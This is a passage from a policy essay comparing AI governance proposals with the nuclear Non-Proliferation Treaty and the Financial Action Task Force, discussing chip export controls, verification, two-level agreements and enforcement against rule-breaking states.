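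The IAEA's 35-member board can act by vote even when some members object. In September it referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet aligned with Hezbollah. But Russia and China have vetoes at the Security Council.

Iran is the hardest current test of the treaty. Before June 2025, inspectors visited its facilities almost daily. That month the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel started bombing the next day. The United States soon joined in, and both countries attacked again in February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

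The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA can no longer locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. If all of it is enriched to 60%, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the missing stock could supply about ten after further enrichment. Most of the enrichment work is already done, because at 60% there is less than one atom of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, compared with about 140 in natural uranium.

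Iranian politicians have responded by threatening to leave the treaty. Members of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill in September, and 130 of them signed a statement saying inspections had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies pick targets, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. Under Article X, Iran would have to give three months' notice and explain what extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It had not given notice by 23 November, when a foreign ministry spokesman said Iran was still a party, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*.

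Iran had given other governments good reason for suspicion by enriching uranium to 60%, which no power station needs. But the attacks also made the treaty less attractive. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors can now see that a member under near-daily inspection was bombed, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built weapons, was not. Iran's critics still benefit from its membership, because it gives the board a legal basis for demanding access and would require Iran to announce a withdrawal.

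### Uranium and chips

People who want an AI treaty often borrow from the NPT, as Scher and colleagues did for their draft. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Only states whose AI rules had passed the agency's checks could import advanced chips. This condition resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on inspections, and the small number of chip makers would make it easier to enforce.

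In other respects, chips are much harder to control than uranium. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, far below weapons grade, so an inspector can tell the two apart by testing a sample. AI chips have no such grades, and the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a forbidden model on the same day.

The amount of material a bomb needs also hardly changes, because physics sets it, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, perhaps to a third each year. If bomb design improved at that rate, the IAEA's 25 kilograms would shrink to less than half a gram within ten years, and no inspectorate could keep track of it. This may be the greatest weakness in the comparison. The NPT is so hard to amend that it never has been. That is tolerable for a treaty about uranium, but a fixed cap on training would soon stop working if it were as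 hard to change.

Inspectors could still track advanced chips and look for undeclared training runs. Belfield would start by giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, then track its owners and audit chips at random. This would reveal missing chips, much as the IAEA's accounts reveal missing uranium. To learn what chips are doing, an auditor could send some of them a cryptographic puzzle without warning. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run or with something legal, so a failed answer would be a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. Someone would first have to create an agency to do this, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which was already 13 years old when the NPT took effect.

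The number of states that can safely stay outside an agreement depends on the danger. Five states built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, counting North Korea after its exit and South Africa, which dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. There has been no nuclear war, and most people would call that a partial success. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It alongside a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets a stricter standard for AI. Its notes compare a single superintelligence built by a non-party to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and its text would deny AI chips to every state that did not join. If that view of the danger is right, an AI treaty with the NPT's record would be a failure. But a treaty that left out a few states could still prevent a lot of harm if the main danger is misuse of models somewhat better than today's.

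Security guarantees are also difficult to transfer to AI. Germany, Japan and South Korea could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them. A leading AI power could make a similar offer to its allies, such as access to its best models for cyber defence if they stay below a cap. The allies would want to know how reliable the offer was. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT, with assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders, but Russia invaded twenty years later. No American guarantee could reassure China, which worries mainly about the United States.

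Applied to AI, the NPT's basic bargain would also restrain the wrong states. The treaty was meant to stop the bomb from spreading to new countries, so it allowed five countries to keep theirs. A similar treaty for AI would bar some 190 states from building frontier models, while the United States and China, where the most dangerous models are likely to appear first, would promise only to negotiate limits on their own. Washington and Moscow had to limit their nuclear arsenals through separate agreements, beginning in 1972. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

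## Could a democratic core with minimum obligations for every state work?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts its strictest duties on states without nuclear weapons. A two-level AI agreement could do the reverse. The United States and other democracies would form a core with the heaviest duties, and every other state would accept a short list of lighter ones. China fits this design badly, because it has the second-largest AI industry but would owe only the minimum.

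Published plans already describe most parts of such an arrangement. Belfield describes several, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes several more.

### What each level would owe

Belfield begins with rules inside each country. Companies would tell their government before a frontier training run. Later, regulators might refuse permission unless a company made a convincing case that the run was safe, as nuclear regulators do for power stations. Companies would also have to secure their models, report large data centres and share test results before release.

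Trager and colleagues propose that each government license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company.

The table sorts these ideas into two levels. Both the sorting and the choice of 10²⁶ FLOP are illustrative, although Belfield describes that figure as an emerging standard.

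| Who owes it | Duty | Where the idea comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every state | Give notice of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and test the models | Belfield; Amodei for the tests |
| Every state | Report clusters of more than 1,000 advanced chips | Trager and colleagues |
| Every state | Protect model weights from theft | Belfield and Amodei |
| Every state | Warn other governments of serious incidents | Amodei wants prompt reports from companies; the duty to warn other governments is an illustration |
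| Every state | Refuse chips and computing power to anyone evading the rules | Illustration, based on existing export-control groups |
| Core only | Admit embedded evaluators and limit the pace of development | Amodei's September essay |
| Core only | Share chips and adopt safeguards against repression | Amodei |

Even the minimum obligations would be hard to meet. The research organisation RAND grades the security of model weights from one to five. At level three, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at level five it can resist the most capable states. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three. Few governments could promise level five for their companies, so the minimum might start at level three and rise over time.

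Testing achieves little if a government can ignore an alarming result. The minimum should therefore oblige governments to block the release of any model that fails until its developer has fixed the problem. It would not cap training, so the sixteenth state could announce its run of 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, pass the tests and release the model legally.

To see whether that would be worth having, consider the five developers from the earlier example, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the core's rules lower a developer's risk to 0.2%, as before, and the minimum duties lower it to 1%.

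| Arrangement | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if failures coincide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 9.6% | 2% |
| Three core members, two outsiders with no duties | 4.5% | 2% |
| All five accept only the minimum | 4.9% | 1% |
| Three core members, two others on the minimum | 2.6% | 1% |

On these invented numbers, the two-level agreement does better than a democracies-only agreement or a universal but shallow one if failures are independent. If failures coincide, the core's extra effort adds nothing and all the improvement comes from the minimum obligations. The result depends on the assumption that notice, testing and security halve a developer's risk, which nobody has shown.

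The minimum obligations also do little to slow any state's AI development, so the core could safely sustain a long slowdown only if China accepted a limit on pace as well.

### A small club with a long reach

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has run something like a two-level system for decades. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income), and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. About 40 members write its standards, which have no legal force, and more than 150 other countries and territories belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow them. The members include China and Saudi Arabia, so the core is not limited to democracies.

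Officials visit each country and grade both its laws and how well they work. In a talk hosted by the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explains that a country with too many failing grades becomes eligible for a public list. It gets some time to improve and goes on the list if it does too little. Most listed countries go on the "grey list", with a plan of things to fix.

The "black list" is for the worst cases. In June 2025 it included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to ICBA's *FATF updates money laundering, terrorist financing lists* (2025). Croatia, a democracy and an EU member, was removed from the grey list that month, and Bolivia was added. The lists therefore depend on how a state behaves rather than on whether it is a democracy.

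A place on the FATF's grey list carries no official penalty, but banks react to it. Regulators expect banks to check risky customers more closely and fine those that don't. Morse puts the fines for failures of this kind at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks can easily add the list to the models they use to judge which customers are risky. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive, and some banks stop serving it. The country's own banks ask their government for stricter laws, which banks rarely do.

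About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) finds that when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) listed countries, international banks moved resources out of them, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with such laws. In the Philippines, foreign banks cut their lending sharply after the FATF threatened a harsher listing, and companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad pushed for new laws.

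Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, dispute this explanation. When they repeated the analysis of bank flows with more complete data, the effect of listing disappeared. They also found no effect on foreign holdings of shares and bonds. They studied investment and bank flows rather than laws, so listing may still have changed what governments did. Ministers may have feared financial losses that did not follow, or the embarrassment of sharing a list with North Korea. But an AI agreement should not count on markets to punish a state automatically. Members would do better to write the restrictions on chips into their own export laws.

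### Good laws on paper

A country can pass a law to get off a list and then ignore the law. The FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still struggled to make them work. This is why the FATF grades laws and results separately.

The states that write the rules do not always follow them best. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, to see which would ask for the proper identification that international standards require. Firms in tax havens asked for it more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

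Compliance that exists only on paper would be more dangerous in an AI agreement. A government could pass a strong testing law but give its regulator too few staff to enforce it. Inspectors would therefore have to check results directly, for example by counting the chips in a data centre and comparing the total with the government's register.

Outsiders also complain that they have no vote. Morse calls the FATF "a very unequal system", whose founders told other countries to comply with the rules whether or not those countries had helped make them. In its June 2026 statement, reproduced by the Government of Bermuda (2026), the FATF "calls on all members and urges all jurisdictions" to take extra care with the riskiest countries. Bermuda has no seat of its own at the FATF, but it passes the FATF's lists on to its financial firms.

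A small body can spread rules well beyond its membership without giving outsiders a vote, at least when those outsiders need something the members control. But this may hurt ordinary people. When banks leave a poor country because checking its customers costs more than they earn there, families lose a cheap way to receive money from abroad. An AI agreement should aim its restrictions at large purchases of advanced chips, so that a hospital in a listed country could still buy a few.

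The FATF is also slow. Assessors' findings on Bosnia and Herzegovina became final in December 2024, but the country did not agree to an action plan with the FATF and its regional body until June 2026, according to FATF (2026). Five training runs of 100 days each would fit in those eighteen months. An AI agency would therefore need the power to pause chip deliveries within weeks, before finishing a full assessment.

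### Certifying countries or inspecting companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own AI companies, and the organization would check whether the government's rules and enforcement met a common standard. The proposal draws on the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

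Aviation shows that rivals can share minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the UN aviation agency's standards and can bar airlines from countries that don't. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards.

Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. A stricter version would require a country to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments usually hope that others will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker, but here a government that failed to enforce the restrictions would lose its own access to this trade. Trager and colleagues admit that the scheme could unravel if a country with a very large market left.

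The import rule would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A car shows no trace of the AI used to design it, just as a circuit board showed no trace of the CFCs used to clean it. Members could more realistically bar AI models and online services from uncertified countries.

A bigger gap is that the plan covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services, because they expect military arms control to take longer. A government could escape the rules by making a company's training run a military project. To prevent this, the minimum duties would have to cover every large run, perhaps requiring fewer details about secret ones, though defence ministries would resist even that.

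Belfield's International AI Agency would look more closely at companies and data centres, although he sees the two plans as points on a spectrum. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would first agree on common tests, then check whether companies kept their published promises, and only later inspect data centres. The agency would also help poorer countries with skills and computing power.

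Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would reserve advanced chips for countries the agency had approved. It could leave most electronics unrestricted. He cites an estimate that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

Belfield would add a joint project in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies carry out the largest training runs together. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps later to nobody else. This would give the core an enforceable limit on frontier training, because companies outside the project would lack the hardware. The project would also concentrate power. Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions and consult its allies, who could object or leave. A core could work without such a project if separate companies were subject to evaluators and limits on pace.

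### Chips in return for conduct

A state has no reason to accept duties in exchange for advanced chips if it will never get them or will get them anyway. Chips can influence a state's behaviour only if it receives them for complying and loses them for breaking the rules.

Let *V* be the value of the chips a state wants and *C* the cost of the minimum duties. Let *s* be the share of *V* that the state could obtain without permission, through smuggling or its own factories, and *q* the chance that exporters will keep their promise to supply it. If inspectors always catch cheating, the state gains by complying when

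q × (1 − s) × V > C

Suppose *V* is 10 and *C* is 4. A Gulf state with no chip industry (*s* = 0) that fully trusts the exporters compares 10 with 4 and complies. A state that can get 30% of the value anyway and thinks the exporters have only an even chance of keeping their word compares 3.5 with 4 and refuses. If its trust rose to 80%, it would compare 5.6 with 4 and comply. Even the Gulf state would cheat if inspectors caught only 30% of cheats, because it would lose an average of 3 by cheating and save 4.

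American policy has given China little reason for trust. Washington has both loosened and tightened its chip rules since late 2025, without publicly tying either change to how Chinese companies tested their models. Belfield points out that a chip agreement would at least offer China a way to get the restrictions loosened, which a plain export ban doesn't.

Amodei would let states join his coalition once they met its standards, which include safeguards against repression. If access to chips required those safeguards too, *C* could be higher than any plausible *V* for the Communist Party. A two-level agreement would therefore need to let core members sell some chips to any state that met the minimum duties, but share them freely only with each other. The drawback is that the core would be selling chips to governments that might use them for repression.

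### Arming a rival

The same chips could also help China's armed forces or help China catch up in AI. Exporters can't take chips back after delivery. A state could comply for three years, buy 100,000 chips a year, then break the agreement and keep all 300,000.

Some features of chips reduce this danger. According to Belfield, companies must keep buying new generations to stay at the frontier, so old stocks lose value quickly. He also describes hardware controls that manufacturers could add:

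- A *location check* measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away.
- A *networking limit* slows the links between chips, which makes it hard to combine thousands of them for one large training run.
- A *remote licence* needs regular renewal, and the chip slows down or stops if the renewal doesn't arrive.

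These controls need more development, and buyers may not want them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A government that worries about hidden shutdown features is unlikely to welcome official ones controlled by the US government.

Members could rent out computing power instead of selling chips. The hardware would stay in a member country, where the owner could see who was using it and cut off a rule-breaker the same day. The United States has instead restricted Chinese companies' access to such rentals. Supervised rental is probably the better offer for a safety agreement, although Chinese companies would have to trust a foreign data centre with their data and plans.

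If the number of chips offered is small enough to be safe, it may also be too small to change Beijing's mind. An extra 100,000 H100-equivalents would add only about 11% to what Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026. A million would be far more tempting but would more than double that supply. A phased exchange, with larger deliveries after each successful round of inspections, would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

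### China refuses the minimum

If the core offered this exchange and China refused, members would continue to withhold chips and would bar Chinese AI services from their markets. They could also put China on a public list, but there is little reason to think that would work. Iran reported to the FATF four times between January 2024 and August 2025 with no material change in the status of its action plan, according to FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*. China is much larger than Iran and could retaliate, for example by cutting off rare earths.

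Listing may have worked on Russia, which was on the FATF's first blacklist in 2000 and came off in 2002 after passing a law against money laundering. But Russia was economically weak then and wanted to join the FATF, which it did in 2003. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not blacklisted it again despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Listing seems to work best when a country depends more on FATF members than they do on it.

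The agreement would still have value if China refused, since it could cover about 90% of the world's AI compute. In the five-developer example, the total independent risk would be about 2.6% if both outsiders accepted the minimum, 3.6% if only one did, and 4.5% if neither did. But the core would have to treat any limit on its own pace as temporary.

A state might also accept some obligations and refuse others. Chinese rules already require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public. China might agree to warn other states of incidents and to test its largest models, but refuse to report its chips to an agency that the United States helped to create. The core could accept equivalent conduct from states that do not join, as the Montreal Protocol does for non-parties that comply, and release some chips for each duty that inspectors could confirm.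 It should offer only further talks in return for promises that inspectors could not confirm.

The agency would need some independence from the core. Amodei's coalition would also be a military partnership whose members produced AI-powered drones and shared AI-driven intelligence. If officials from that partnership also ran the inspections, China would have good reason to suspect them of spying. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because the allies fear Chinese espionage.

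### A foreign company trains in a non-democratic state

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a data centre in a Gulf monarchy. The host state would not qualify for the core, but the minimum duties would require it to report the cluster and give notice of the run. The United States would apply the core's rules to the company wherever it trained. The exporters of the chips could also make the host's next delivery depend on compliance.

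The design looks strongest in this case. The host needs imported chips and can't easily replace them. Belfield warns that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their access, but they could remove those limits by changing their AI rules, without changing their political systems. If the host lacked qualified inspectors, it could use the service that Trager and colleagues suggest, in which international staff monitor companies at a government's request and the government imposes any penalties.

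The rules would have to count a company's total compute across all countries. Otherwise the company could divide its training run equally among four host countries and use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each, just under the threshold. Trager and colleagues anticipate this and want data centres to report when customers are training frontier models.

Having two governments inspect one run could still create problems, because the host might use an inspection to learn the company's methods or let someone steal the weights. One possible solution is for the host's inspectors to count chips and check physical security while American inspectors examine the code and test the model. The United States could also refuse permission for the run if the building's security fell below the agreed level.

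Enforcement would be harder if the company came from a state that had refused the minimum. A Chinese company might rent the same building, and its own government would not enforce the core's rules on it. The host would have to make the company give notice, submit the model for testing and fix any failures, or turn it away. Belfield calls a country that sells computing power without such rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. He proposes to stop sending it advanced chips. That would limit its growth, but the chips it already had would keep working for years unless they carried remote licences.

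### A core member breaks the rules

The core could manage a breach by a small member. Suppose a company in one of the smaller European democracies secretly trains a model above the core's limit. Its government might have 30 days to stop the run and open an investigation. If the government did nothing, the other members could suspend the country's share of chips. Morse reports that the FATF once threatened to suspend Turkey, one of its own members, and that the threat helped persuade Turkey to change its laws.

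The United States, however, never went on the grey list, even though FATF assessors gave it the lowest possible grade in 2016 for its rules on identifying who really owns a company. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. A country with a smaller financial system would probably have had to worry more about the consequences.

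In a democratic core, the United States would have most of the compute and design most of the chips, so the other members couldn't punish it by withholding Nvidia's products. They could delay Dutch chip-making machines or Korean memory, but this would also hurt their own companies and raise questions about American military protection. Trager and colleagues worry about a cascade in which other members stop enforcing the rules once a key state leaves. States outside the core would also have little reason to keep meeting their minimum obligations. China, for example, could reasonably ask why it should report its training runs if the United States had stopped.

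The best protection may therefore be for Congress to write the core's duties into US law, so that courts could enforce them against a company or a federal agency and employees could report violations. A president could still ask Congress to repeal the law, but other governments would have some warning. The agreement could also release everyone from the limits on pace if its agency found that a leading member had broken them, while keeping the duties to test models, secure weights and report incidents. Those duties are useful to a state even in a race, because they reduce the danger from its own models.

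### Who checks, who decides and who votes

Trager and colleagues suggest leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, which protects trade secrets. They note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn about nuclear technology. But the United States would not trust a Chinese regulator's report on a Chinese laboratory, and China would have the same doubts about an American one. Certifying the regulator may be enough for ordinary members, but the agency overseeing the agreement would need some direct access in the United States and China.

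It could limit that access to hardware. International inspectors would check chips against a register and confirm how heavily a cluster was used, while national regulators would read the code and run the dangerous-capability tests. This is much less intrusive than the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which American and Chinese inspectors must both approve medium-sized runs. It would also reveal less, because inspectors would learn that a large run had taken place but would have to rely partly on the national regulator to tell them whether the model was safe.

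Voting power would influence who joined. Trager and colleagues want the organization's board to include states with and without frontier AI industries, technical experts and civil society. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reserves ten seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology and updates the list as countries change. They also warn that powerful states may not join unless they have extra influence.

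One workable arrangement would let the core vote on its own extra duties and let every state that had accepted the minimum obligations vote on changes to them. Changing the minimum might require majorities of both the frontier states and the rest, much as decisions by the Montreal Protocol's fund require support from both richer and poorer members. But with only two frontier states, the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. A state that had not accepted the minimum would have no vote, but it could comment on the rules and respond to the evidence against it before the agency cut off its chip supply.

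No voting rule could bind a state that refused to join. The Security Council could require every state at least not to help evaders, just as Resolution 1540 imposed duties on every state, but only if none of the five permanent members vetoed the measure.

Decisions about individual states need a different procedure, because governments protect their allies. The agency's staff could apply published criteria, and their finding would stand unless two-thirds of the members voted to overturn it. The World Trade Organization's rule for disputes is even stronger, since members adopt a panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it or a party appeals. But the United States has blocked new appointments to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 and now has no judges, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing. An AI agency would need a rule that kept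 its inspectors and judges in office until governments agreed on their replacements.
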